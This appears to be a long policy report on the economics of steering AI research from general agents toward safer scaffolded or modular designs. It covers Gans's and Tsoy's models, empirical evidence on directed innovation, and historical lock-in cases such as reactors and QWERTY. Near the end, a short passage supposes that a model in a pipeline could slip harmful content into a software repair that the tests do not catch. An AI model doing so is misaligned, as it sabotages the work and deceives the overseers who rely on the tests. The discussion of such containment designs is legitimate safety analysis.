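Gans's model has two rounds of research, and each successful round raises a design's quality by one step. The harm from a harmful design, H, is equivalent to between one and two steps of quality, so such a design is worth using only after two advances. Sectors of the economy differ in which design suits them.

Without regulation, researchers divide equally between the designs at first. If only one design advances, more than half of them work on it in the second round because it pays better, although they are free to switch and past advances don't make further research on it easier. If only the leader advances again, its inventors earn half a step of quality, averaged over the economy. If only the other design advances, it catches up but has to compete with the leader's existing version, which is free by then, and its inventors earn a quarter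 of a step.

A planner who cares about harm may also put more research into the leader. Suppose that the whole economy has used the leader and found it harmful, while the alternative has not yet advanced and still has a 0.3 chance of being harmful. If research improves only the leader, its quality reaches 2 and its net value is 2 − H, where H is the size of the harm. If research improves only the alternative, its quality reaches 1 and its expected net value is 1 − 0.3H. When H is 1.2, the leader is worth 0.80 and the alternative 0.64, so the planner assigns most researchers to the harmful leader. When H is 1.6, the leader is worth 0.40 and the alternative 0.52, so the planner favours the alternative. The two values are equal when H is about 1.43.

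Gans calls this doubling down. The usual argument for diversity is that a second design gives society an alternative if the first proves harmful. Improving the first design until its benefits exceed its harm also prepares for that possibility, and can be better if the second design is far behind and might be harmful too. If the whole economy has used the leading design without an incident, the planner again gives it more than half of the research.

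In other cases, the model's market neglects the less harmful design. If the leading design is harmful, H is 1.6 and the alternative's chance of harm is 0.3, the market still puts most researchers on the leader, while the planner would put most on the alternative. If both designs have advanced and use has exposed harm from only one, the market divides researchers equally. The planner would move some researchers to the other design but keep some on the harmful one, because some sectors have little use for the other.

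The case for doubling down assumes that harm stays the same while benefits grow. More capable agents can probably do more damage, and if harm grows in proportion to quality, a design whose harm exceeds its benefit after one advance is still not worth using after two. The argument also fails if H is greater than 2, because no advance possible in the model would then make the leader worth using. People who fear a catastrophe from general agents believe something like this. Research in the model raises only quality, but AI companies also study how to make their existing systems less harmful. If that work succeeds, H falls and the case for the leader becomes stronger.

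### Liability, taxes, bans and subsidies

Gans compares four policies a government could adopt after learning that the leading design is harmful. It could ban research on that design, ban its use, tax its use by the amount of the harm, or hold the users and suppliers of either design liable if harm occurs. He finds that liability does at least as well as the tax, the tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on research does worst.

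A ban on researching the harmful design and a ban on using it both send all researchers to the alternative, the latter because nobody can earn money by improving a product that customers may not use. But a ban on research alone lets companies keep using the harmful design in its present form, which does more harm than good. A ban on use prevents this, but it also rules out an improved version that would be worth having. If inventors expected the government to lift the ban once such a version existed, they might keep working on it anyway.

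A tax on the leader equal to its harm discourages its use while it is poor and allows it to return if it improves enough. But the alternative is untaxed, although it may also be harmful. Suppose the harm H is 1.2, the leader has advanced twice, and the alternative has advanced once and has a 0.3 chance of being harmful. In the best outcome, 56% of the economy uses the leader. With the tax, only 44% does, because users of the alternative ignore its expected harm of 0.36. The tax also draws too many researchers to the alternative. If the government can tax only the leader, the best tax in this example is 0.75 rather than the full 1.2.

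Liability applies to both designs, so users of the alternative account for its possible harm before anyone knows whether that harm exists. They expect to pay 0.30 rather than 0.36 because Gans caps payments at the product's value. With liability, 53% of the economy uses the leader, which is close to the best share.

Liability has an advantage partly because Gans compares only policies that take effect after evidence arrives, which rules out a tax set in advance. If crowding were not a problem, a government could reach the best outcome by setting such a tax on every design according to its expected harm, but Gans thinks it would be hard in practice to tax a product that nobody has used.

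The cap on payments is a much larger problem for AI than in this example. If a disaster would cost 100, a company can pay only 1, and the chance of the disaster is 10%, the company expects to lose 0.1 while society expects to lose 10. Gans notes that in another model of AI regulation, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), unlimited liability gives the best outcome. He also accepts that very large harm strengthens the case for bans. Liability also requires courts to identify who caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that this is difficult when a developer, an application builder and a user have all contributed to what an AI system did.

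Charging for harm does nothing about crowding, which occurs even when no design is harmful. To address crowding, Hopenhayn and Squintani propose subsidising less profitable or less feasible lines of research through grants, prizes or tax relief, and suggest that levies on patent profits could help pay for the subsidies. A government could use both liability to discourage harm and subsidies to spread research more widely, but it would still have to decide which lines of research to subsidise.

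### Customers who pay for safety

Companies may invest in safety without any of these policies if their customers want it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. One of his examples is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. An agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, so the agencies will pay more for a safer model or further train the model they have.

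The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each business over the price of access. The businesses then decide how much safety training to add before competing for customers. More training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The provider's training helps every business, while a business's own training helps only that business but fits its work better.

Competition between the businesses generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. The provider may spend too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value its safety work creates. Suppose it charges a subscription, it and its customers have equal bargaining power, and 10,000 of its training examples help a business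 as much as 100 of the business's own. If the businesses also do some training, the provider collects about a quarter of the examples that would be best for the industry.

This shortfall doesn't necessarily make the products less safe. As long as the businesses still add their own training, they make up the difference, but less efficiently, because each pays separately for work the provider could have done once. If the provider does all the training, nobody makes up for what it leaves out.

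Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards and larger fines can raise spending on safety, but strict rules reduce profits and may drive the provider out of the market or lead businesses to stop using the model. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, at a cost to the public. They work best when they go to whoever pays for additional training, which is the businesses if they train the model themselves and the provider otherwise.

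The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes much weaker private incentives. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. Much of this harm also falls on people who are not customers, such as those shown in AI-generated sexual images without their consent. In this account, competition makes safety worse because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

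The two accounts mostly concern different harms and different competitors. The travel agency's accident is immediate, easy to trace and bad for the agency's own business. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and his main model has only one provider, so it doesn't include a race between developers to release first. His results are a good reason to expect that companies will make agents more reliable at the tasks customers pay for, but not that they will protect strangers enough.

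Demand for safety does not necessarily help alternative designs. In Tsoy's model, companies buy more safety training for the AI system they already use, which improves the dominant design and could extend its lead. An alternative gains only if it prevents accidents at lower cost than additional training. For example, a travel agency might prefer a scaffolded design in which ordinary code handles every question about cancellations.

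### Which models predict neglect

The answers below apply to markets without government intervention and take each model's assumptions as given.

| Model | Too little research on alternatives? | When |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur | Possibly | Use improves the leader much more than its rivals, and the leader's early advantage came from chance |
| Acemoglu (2011) | Yes | The alternative will find customers only later, after others have improved on the first inventions |
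| Bryan and Lemus | Sometimes | The alternative is more valuable but harder to develop, or its inventors keep less of its value |
| Hopenhayn and Squintani | Yes | Agents are the hot area, researchers duplicate one another's work, and the pool of researchers is limited |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | No direct prediction | Adoption that is hard to reverse is a reason to adopt slowly, and an alternative could make reversal cheaper |
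| Gans | Sometimes | The leader is harmful, its harm is large, and the alternative is probably safe; or both have advanced and only one has proved harmful |
| Tsoy | No direct prediction | The provider may spend too little on safety, but the model has only one design |

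## How strongly research follows incentives in other industries

The models discussed so far depend on how much research shifts when profits change. Nobody has measured this for AI designs, but economists have measured it for cars, vaccines, medicines and factory machinery.

### Cars and the price of fuel

Fuel taxes work much like a charge on harm, so they are a fairly direct test of whether such a charge redirects research. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) sorted car patents into "dirty" (combustion engines) and "clean" (electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles). They followed 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. They counted only inventions that the inventor had tried to patent in Europe, Japan and the United States, to screen out trivial ones.

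Aghion and colleagues compared carmakers exposed to different fuel prices, since fuel prices change along with much else in the economy and a simple comparison over time would prove little. Carmakers' exposure differs because governments tax fuel differently and firms sell in different places. The researchers used the countries where each firm had sought patents between 1965 and 1985 to estimate where it expected to sell, then gave it an average of those countries' fuel prices. The average for a firm with most of its early patents in Germany mostly reflected German prices.

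When a firm's fuel price was 10% higher, it applied for about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones the next year. Higher electricity prices had the opposite effect, which makes it less likely that general worry about the climate explains the result. One alternative statistical method gave a much smaller effect on clean patents, too small to distinguish from zero. However, Aghion and colleagues doubt its assumptions fit their data.

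They also found path dependence. A firm with 10% more past dirty patents produced 5.6% more new dirty ones, and a firm with 10% more past clean patents produced about 3% more new clean ones. A firm with 10% more past dirty patents also produced 1.4% more new clean ones, so experience with combustion engines helped a little with the rival technology. If AI is similar, a company that has spent years on agents may be better placed than a newcomer to develop an alternative design, even though it is more likely to continue with agents.

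In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the stock of clean knowledge overtook the dirty stock only well after 2030 when fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level, but in 2020 when fuel prices rose permanently by 40%. The same price rise had much less effect when they removed path dependence from the simulation, because path dependence also helps clean technology once firms begin to shift toward it.

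They also looked separately at "grey" patents, for combustion engines that use less fuel. The equivalent in AI would be work that makes general agents safer. Higher fuel prices had no clear effect on grey patents. Government research subsidies, by contrast, raised grey patents but had no detectable effect on clean ones, probably because most of the money was meant for fuel efficiency. A subsidy for "AI safety" could likewise pay for improvements to general agents unless its terms favoured other designs.

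When Aghion and colleagues counted hybrids as grey instead of clean, the estimated effect of fuel prices on clean patents fell by a third and was no longer statistically significant.

### Vaccines and medicines

Drug companies respond to larger markets as well, at least with products nearly ready to test on people. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examined three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. A fund announced in 1986 protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits over side effects. In 1991 the government's disease control agency recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began paying the full cost of flu vaccination. The policies were meant to increase the use of existing vaccines, so any effect on research was a by-product.

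Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 clinical trials a year for each affected disease. Afterwards, they started 1.2 to 1.3 more a year, relative to unaffected diseases. The study is known for this "2.5-fold increase", which means that the additional trials alone were about 2.5 times the earlier number. The rise came roughly a year after each policy and lasted until the data ended in 1999. Trials for the unaffected diseases did not fall, so companies seem to have added research instead of moving it from one vaccine to another.

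The 1986 fund covered four groups of vaccines, but trials rose clearly for only two of them, whooping cough and diphtheria-tetanus. Research spending rose by just 6 cents or so a year for each extra dollar of expected annual sales. Finkelstein estimates that for most of the diseases the new research was socially wasteful, because it mainly took sales from existing vaccines. In one case, however, the new research brought larger benefits than the extra vaccinations did.

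Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American population to measure how market size affects the number of new drugs. As the baby boomers aged, the market for older people's drugs grew relative to the market for young people's drugs, for reasons unrelated to advances in science. A 1% increase in potential market size brought 4% to 6% more new drugs. According to Healthcare Economist's *How reimbursement affects innovation* (2017), which quotes the study, much of that response came from generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. For new non-generic drugs, Acemoglu and Linn estimated about 5% in a January 2004 draft, and Acemoglu now gives 4% as their baseline estimate.

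More recent evidence comes from China, where the government negotiates large price cuts on new drugs and in return adds them to public insurance. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared trials of new drugs with trials of vaccines, which the policy did not cover, and found that companies started 0.56 more drug trials per disease per year under the policy. The larger number of patients more than made up for the lower price. A government that wanted more verifiable software could similarly promise to buy it in quantity, even at a modest price.

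Earlier stages of research responded much less. Finkelstein found no clear rise in animal trials or patents for the affected vaccines, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, studied Medicare Part D, which extended drug insurance for older Americans, and found no effect of market size on biomedical research in the following decade. So a larger market gets existing ideas tested but doesn't necessarily produce new ones. In AI, this would favour designs like Agentless, which companies could develop into products fairly quickly. Scientist AI still depends on basic research, so the prospect of future customers might do little to advance it.

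### Research that pays off slowly

Cancer drugs offer the nearest parallel to the neglect of designs that take many years to develop. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams began with the fixed term of American patents. Suppose a patent has 15 years left when trials begin. A trial on patients with advanced cancer might show within three years whether a drug prolongs life, which leaves 12 years of protected sales. A trial of a drug that prevents cancer might take 12 years and leave only three, so the preventive drug could be the worse investment even if it did far more good.

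Budish, Roin and Williams found that this bias has a powerful effect on companies, which favour treatments for late-stage cancer over early treatment and prevention. Acemoglu interprets the bias as a difference in markups, and knows of no other study that shows how markups affect the direction of research.

Some preference for quick projects is reasonable, because benefits that come sooner are worth more. The patent term penalizes slow projects further, by reducing the company's earnings without any matching loss to society. Verifiable AI designs that take many years to develop may face a similar penalty. In medicine, a government could change the rule that creates the penalty by starting the patent term when a drug is approved. The penalty in AI would come mostly from the speed of competition, so there is no comparable rule to change.

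### Estimates for three industries

Acemoglu reanalyzed data from three such studies to estimate the basic model's two parameters, path dependence (δ) and the elasticity of substitution (σ). He then added rough figures for harm or markups to calculate the ratio of the best technological lead to the lead the market produces. The products of δ and σ in the table use unrounded values.

| | Automation | Health | Energy |
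|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Patents in 66 countries, 1986–2015 | Medical articles on 279 diseases, 1990–2019 | Car patents of 3,412 firms, 1986–2005 |
| What shifts research | Ageing workforces | Burden of each disease | Fuel prices |
| Path dependence (δ) | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Elasticity (σ) | 1.69 | 1.10 | 2.73 |
| δ × σ | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Best-to-market ratio | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Source of the distortion | Externality: lost earnings of displaced workers | Markups: higher on cures than on prevention | Externality: carbon damage within the United States |

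The health ratio comes from a difference in markups, while the other two come from harm to outsiders, so it is not directly comparable with them. When Acemoglu ignored markups and instead used how many fewer years of healthy life a dollar buys when spent on cures rather than prevention, the ratio was 0.58.

The health figure also has the weakest basis. Acemoglu had no data that separated research on prevention from research on cures, so his σ of 1.10 measures how research moves between diseases. Prevention and cure of the same disease may well be closer substitutes than 1.10 implies. If σ were 2, the same markups would give a ratio of about 0.20. The automation estimate is imprecise because its δ of 0.23 has a standard error of 0.14, so the data are compatible with anything from no path dependence to about 0.5. Alternative versions of the energy calculation gave ratios from 0.37 to 0.74,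 and Acemoglu calls all these results suggestive.

In all three industries, δ multiplied by σ is below 1, the model's threshold for lock-in. Research was skewed towards one technology, but a change in incentives could still shift it back. A δ of 0.19 for cars means that if a firm's ratio of past dirty to clean patents doubled, its ratio of new ones would rise by only about 14%, so an old lead faded unless something else sustained it.

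This is weaker evidence against lock-in than it first appears. Acemoglu calculated σ from a formula that assumes research has settled into a balance between the two technologies. If L is the long-run percentage change in the technology ratio when relative market size changes by 1%, the formula implies

δσ = δ(1 + L) / (1 + δL)

When L is positive, this is below 1 for any δ below 1. For energy, L has to be adjusted for fuel's share of costs, but the result is the same. The calculation could hardly have shown lock-in, so the evidence against lock-in is the low δ itself.

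δ may be too low for the industry as a whole. The car estimate compares each firm with its own average over only four five-year periods, which tends to understate how long a lead lasts. It also removes whatever affected every firm in a given period, including any advantage the whole industry shared. All three industries also had enough research on both technologies to compare, whereas an alternative that researchers had abandoned completely would leave no patents to study.

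### What carries over to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that the direction of research responds to money, sometimes within a year or two. AI companies want profits as much as carmakers do, and there is no obvious reason why they would ignore a change in what customers or governments pay for. Research can change direction without increasing overall. Acemoglu cites work by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999) on air conditioners and water heaters sold in American catalogues between 1957 and 1993. Higher energy prices made the models more efficient but did not significantly change the total amount of technical progress.

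The sizes of these responses are much harder to transfer to AI. Each was a response to an existing cost or market, such as a petrol tax or an insurer's promise to pay. AI developers pay for little of the harm their systems may do to strangers, so the response to fuel prices suggests what might happen under a new charge, not what the market will do without one. Research seems to neglect problems that nobody will pay to solve. Acemoglu and colleagues found that medical research worldwide follows the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. Moscona and Sastry found a similar pattern in agriculture, where breeders protect crops mainly against the pests of rich countries. People who might be harmed by an AI agent but will never buy one are in much the same position as patients in poor countries.

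Agriculture also provides some support for the idea that guardrails could attract research as agents spread. In other work, Moscona and Sastry found that since the mid-twentieth century, breeders have shifted their efforts towards the crops most exposed to extreme heat. The basic model predicts this response when σ is low, as it would be for guardrails that buyers use together with agents. But farmers themselves bear the loss when a crop fails, so they have a strong reason to pay for a hardier one.

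Innovation is also harder to measure in AI than in engines, where patents track it reasonably well. AI companies can keep a training method secret or publish it without a patent, and a single improvement to a language model may help both a general agent and a fixed pipeline like Agentless. Finkelstein had a milder form of this problem, since inventors patent only a small share of successful basic research on vaccines. Bryan and Williams think that in any industry new ideas are very hard to measure and value, and that it is just as hard to establish what inventors would have done under different incentives.

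The car industry also had many more independent decision-makers. The ten largest patent holders owned 36% of clean patents and 47% of dirty ones between 1978 and 2005. By a standard index, clean patenting was about as concentrated as if 43 equal-sized firms had shared it. A handful of companies do most of the research on the most capable AI systems, so an average over thousands of firms is a poor guide to what they will do. A decision by one of them to build its next product around a different design could shift more research than a moderate tax. Economists would also find it hard to reliably estimate the response to incentives from so few companies.

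AI also changes much faster, which could make past research less of an obstacle or more of one. The car and automation estimates assume that knowledge loses 20% of its value each year, so about a third remains after five years. If knowledge about how to build agents lost half its value each year, only 3% would remain, and an early lead would matter less. But in the simulation, clean technology took 15 years to catch up with dirty technology after fuel prices rose 40%. If general agents turned out to be dangerous, a charge that redirected AI research this slowly could come too late, even without lock-in.

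## Historical cases of industries settling on one design

Patent data can't show what happens once one design has almost replaced its rivals, so people who worry about lock-in in AI often turn to historical cases, usually nuclear reactors and the typewriter keyboard. These cases support the worry only if the losing design was better. They can inform policy only if we also know what would have kept that design in use.

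### Nuclear reactors

Most reactors need a moderator, which slows neutrons so they split more uranium atoms, and a coolant, which carries the heat away. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Heavy-water reactors use water made with a heavier form of hydrogen, which absorbs fewer neutrons. A third type uses graphite as the moderator and gas as the coolant.

Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) gives the usual explanation of why they didn't, attributing the success of light water largely to early adoption and heavy development. The United States Navy chose light water for its submarines, where a compact reactor was a great advantage, and this led private companies to invest in the same design for power stations.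 Light-water reactors improved with each one built, and the other designs fell behind. According to Gans, heavy-water reactors had lower running costs at first and were probably safer.

World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) reports that most reactors in use today are pressurised light-water reactors. The number of heavy-water reactors has declined in recent years.

The first big customer was a navy, so this choice was not left to the market alone. A reactor that suits a submarine isn't necessarily the best one for a city. The case is as much a warning about large public buyers as about markets. A defence ministry that bought many general agents could have a similar effect on AI, whatever civilian customers would have preferred.

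Engineers dispute whether heavy-water reactors were safer than light-water ones. If a light-water reactor loses its coolant, it also loses its moderator, and its power falls. In the Canadian heavy-water design, CANDU, the moderator sits in a separate tank, and power rises when coolant is lost. CANDU has two independent shutdown systems, one that drops rods into the core and one that injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Positive Void Coefficient of Reactivity and CANDUs* (2015), either system can stop the reactor within two seconds, and the Commission does not regard the power rise as a safety concern. Meneley and Muzumdar, in *Power Reactor Safety Comparison*, add that engineers have paid less attention to other accidents that can raise a reactor's power, so this feature doesn't settle which type is safer.

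Gas-cooled reactors have a better claim to safety in one kind of accident. A reactor keeps producing some heat after it shuts down, and the fuel can melt if nothing removes that heat. In 2023, engineers at the Shidaowan plant in China cut the power to the pumps and blowers of two gas-cooled reactors, one at a time, and the cores cooled down by themselves. Tsinghua University's INET, which ran the tests, called this the first confirmation that inherently safe reactors exist on a commercial scale. The German safety organisation GRS disagrees with the label, arguing in *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant* that the reactor merely has "inherently safe characteristics", because the design rules out a meltdown but not other accidents. Water leaking into the core, for example, can raise the reactor's power and corrode the graphite. The shutdown rods also worked normally in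 the tests, so the tests showed only that the reactors can lose their leftover heat without powered cooling.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Report Finds That ‘Advanced’ Nuclear Reactor Designs Are No Better* (2021) concludes that three newer reactor families, including gas-cooled ones, are in some respects significantly worse than light-water reactors. But comparing today's designs can't show how good the neglected ones would have become with the same decades of work. Any verdict on lock-in, including one about AI, has this problem, because a neglected design may look inferior either because it always was or because so few people worked on it.

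The losing designs survived where a government kept paying for them. Canada stayed with heavy-water reactors, and India connected another one to its grid in 2025. China's Shidaowan reactor is based on a concept that German engineers developed but never built. Germany closed its only commercial plant of this general type in 1989, after the equivalent of 423 days at full power. China built a small test reactor, then spent about eleven years building the commercial plant at Shidaowan, which opened in December 2023. World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* lists a larger successor on which construction began in November 2026. A country can evidently revive an abandoned design, but slowly and at considerable expense. Revival might be much faster for AI designs that consist mostly of software.

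### The typewriter keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters of his typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming, and Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 typewriters with the QWERTY layout. Rival machines without the jamming problem soon offered other layouts. One had a single row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

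David gives three reasons why QWERTY won anyway:

- Typists' skills had to match the machine. Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and its first users learned it on Remingtons.
- Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists another reason to learn QWERTY, and each typist who learned it gave offices another reason to buy one.
- Typists found it expensive to retrain, whereas manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply. The manufacturers therefore adapted to the typists, and by 1905 the main makers of rival machines offered QWERTY too.

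David's evidence that the result was a mistake came from US Navy experiments in the 1940s with a keyboard layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. In these experiments, retraining typists on the Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in *Reason*, describes the Navy study, which they had tracked down. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 who received more training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the study measured the Dvorak gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY gain from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. August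 Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, had apparently run the experiment himself.

The results of a more careful government study in 1956 favoured QWERTY over the Dvorak keyboard. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY. In a 1973 trial at Western Electric, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training. At that rate, a typist would have to type for about 4,000 hours to recover the time spent on retraining, and some of the gain may have come from practice.

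More recently, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) defends QWERTY on engineering grounds. It reports a test of how well different layouts would have worked on early typewriters, which jammed when neighbouring arms rose one after the other. Typing the text of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would raise neighbouring arms in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. This explains why Sholes's layout was good in 1873, but it is irrelevant to laptops. For modern keyboards, Galbraith and Kay rely mainly on how often common groups of letters alternate between the hands, which is a rather thin test. They also cite a calculation in which Dvorak performs slightly better.

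The keyboard is therefore poor evidence that markets choose badly. Typists may well be stuck with QWERTY because switching would be more trouble than it is worth, but they don't seem to lose much by keeping it. Computers now let people change the layout for free, but they would still have to retrain, and few have switched. Railways illustrate David's three reasons better. According to the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, new lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another.

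### How common lock-in is

Both of these cases are famous because somebody already suspected lock-in. Few people write histories of designs that were rejected for good reason, so well-known cases will make lock-in look more common than it is. David acknowledged that his story "does not establish how much of the world works this way". To measure how common lock-in is, a researcher would have to list many contests between technologies before knowing how they ended, then check how often the worse technology won.

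Laboratory experiments avoid part of the problem, because the experimenter decides which option is worse. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes the economists Hossain and Morgan, who had people choose repeatedly between two competing platforms. In sixty runs, the participants never got stuck on the inferior one. Heggedal and Helland (2012) found the same result, including when the inferior platform started with a monopoly. They then raised some of the payoffs for outcomes that players would not normally settle on. The better platform was still just as attractive by the usual measures, but participants no longer settled on it almost every time. Lock-in seems to depend on details that an observer could easily miss, and nobody knows those details for AI designs.

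### Refrigerants, leaded petrol and electric cars

In other industries, governments did move companies away from an established technology. Gans mentions two inventions by the chemist Thomas Midgley: freon, a CFC refrigerant that turned out to destroy the ozone layer, and the lead additive that stopped petrol engines from knocking. In both cases, governments decided that the harm exceeded the benefits and forced a change to substitutes that cost more at the time. Their rules first encouraged research into the substitutes and then their adoption.

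In these cases the alternative was clearly safer in the respect that mattered. But HFCs, which replaced many CFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments later agreed to cut them too. A substitute chosen because it avoids one harm may cause another, and an alternative AI design that few people have used carries the same risk.

The United States acted much faster on CFCs than on leaded petrol. Lead was a well-known poison when companies began adding it to petrol in the 1920s, but the country did not start to remove it until the 1970s. It acted then partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet limits on other pollutants. It banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978, based on a scientific prediction. Scientists did not report the ozone hole over Antarctica until 1985, and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut CFC production, followed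 in 1987. Governments can therefore act before a harm is obvious, at least when a substitute is cheap, as it was for spray cans.

The switch to electric cars took far longer. Electric and petrol cars shared the roads in the early twentieth century. Gans cites a 1954 source for the fact that petrol cars pollute more, but drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers.

Petrol cars were probably better than the electric cars they beat in 1910. Batteries were heavy and gave a short range, so petrol suited most buyers, and the harm to everyone else became important only later, when there were many more cars. Demand for consumer electronics then helped to revive the electric car. From the 1990s onwards, manufacturers developed lithium-ion batteries for camcorders, phones and laptops, which made the batteries cheap and light enough for carmakers to use. An alternative AI design could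 similarly rely on a market of its own, such as verified software for aircraft, until it was good enough to compete elsewhere.

### The case against steering

Some people who work on AI safety doubt that anyone can steer the field from agents to a safer design, because the safer design would still have to compete. One of them extends this objection to any profitable technology that does harm. People can reduce the harm directly, add safeguards, restrict the technology, or develop a substitute that does the same job without the harm but is slightly less competitive. The critic thinks the last option appeals to people because it sounds good, and that they overestimate their influence over technology. Plastic billiard balls, for instance, spared elephants, but they replaced ivory mainly because they were far cheaper.

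Defenders of steering point to renewable energy, which they say supplies around 40% of the European Union's total. The critic replies that this is a share of electricity, not of all energy, and that solar power supplies only about 2% of the energy used worldwide. Both figures can be right, since much of the world's energy use is still fuel for transport, heating and industry. The critic also reasonably asks for proof that subsidies, rather than ordinary technical progress, made solar power competitive. The car patent estimates are the right kind of evidence, but they concern research rather than a completed change of technology.

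A more moderate critic accepts that steering sometimes works but expects the same effort to achieve more if it went into safeguards or regulation. For climate change, this critic would rather use nuclear power, which already exists, or cool the planet directly. Neither has a strong record. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from around 17% in the mid-1990s to 9% in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association, and nobody has tried to cool the planet on a large scale.

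The replacement of CFCs and leaded petrol doesn't fully support either side. The substitutes cost more and governments restricted the old products, so neither market forces nor research alone explains the substitutes' success. In these cases research and restriction each needed the other, though the critic treats them as rival strategies. A restriction is easier to pass when a substitute exists, and a more expensive substitute sells much better once the old product is restricted.

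### Conditions for steering, and whether AI meets them

Four conditions help to explain why refrigerants and petrol changed faster than cars did.

| Condition | Refrigerants | Leaded petrol | Electric cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Damage to the ozone layer, first predicted and then measured | Lead in people's blood | Smog, and later climate change |
| Near substitute | HFCs, in modified versions of the same machines | Unleaded petrol, in cars built to use it | None with a similar range until batteries improved |
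| Few producers | A few large chemical companies | A few makers of the additive | A larger number of carmakers |
| Binding rule | Cuts in production under a treaty | Limits on lead content | For decades, mostly exhaust limits that petrol cars could meet |

AI comes closest to meeting the condition on producers. A handful of companies build the most capable general agents, so a rule would have to apply only to them at first. This advantage shrinks as more developers release capable models that anyone can download.

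Safer designs can substitute for general agents in some tasks, such as software repair, where Agentless can do the job. Scientist AI would be a poorer substitute for someone who wants an assistant to run a project for a week. Switching to it would be more like replacing a petrol car with an electric one in 1910 than buying a fridge that uses a different refrigerant.

People can see AI agents making serious mistakes, but the catastrophe that Bengio and colleagues fear has not happened, and there is no agreed measurement comparable to ozone readings. The aerosol ban shows that a prediction of harm can be enough to justify regulation, but other scientists could test the chemistry behind that prediction, and consumers had to change little. Waiting for visible damage worked tolerably well for lead and CFCs because the damage built up gradually, but it would be a bad plan for a harm that arrived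 all at once.

No government has set a date by which companies must replace general agents with another design, so AI does not meet the condition on binding rules. Such a rule would also be harder to write than the earlier ones. An inspector can measure the lead in a litre of petrol, and a treaty can list the chemicals it restricts. But a coding agent and a scaffolded system may contain the same model and much of the same code, and differ mainly in which part chooses the next step. A company could move that choice back to the model with a software update.

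## Tests of scaffolded and modular designs

A rule against general agents would be worthwhile only if the designs that replaced them were safer. Researchers have tested parts of the scaffolded and modular designs, mostly on small models, and in some cases have measured what was sacrificed for safety.

### Splitting a task into steps

In a scaffolded design, a programmer divides the work into steps in advance. To repair a large program, for example, ordinary code can send a model the bug report and a list of file names, and prompt it to pick the files to look at. The code checks that those files exist, sends their contents to the model in a new call with a prompt to fix the bug, and then runs the program's tests. Everything passes between the steps as text, so a person can read it and stop the process at any point.

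The code also restricts what the model can do. A model in this pipeline can't send an email, even if it would given the chance, because no step allows it. But the restriction covers only the pipeline. The repair is itself software, and a model could put something harmful in it that the tests don't catch.

In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed building all advanced AI along similar lines. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* described a large collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. One service might translate documents and another design circuits, while others developed new services. Drexler argued that such a collection could give people what they wanted from a superintelligent agent without anyone having to build one. He didn't test this experimentally, and companies have since built general agents. One obvious reason is that customers can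 give these agents a goal without paying someone to divide up the work.

Other researchers wanted to split tasks to train models. Dung and Mai (2025) describe one such method, from 2018, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. A person breaks a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers then train those AIs to match what the person and the AIs achieved together. The resulting model can do the hard task by itself, so the finished product may not include the readable steps.

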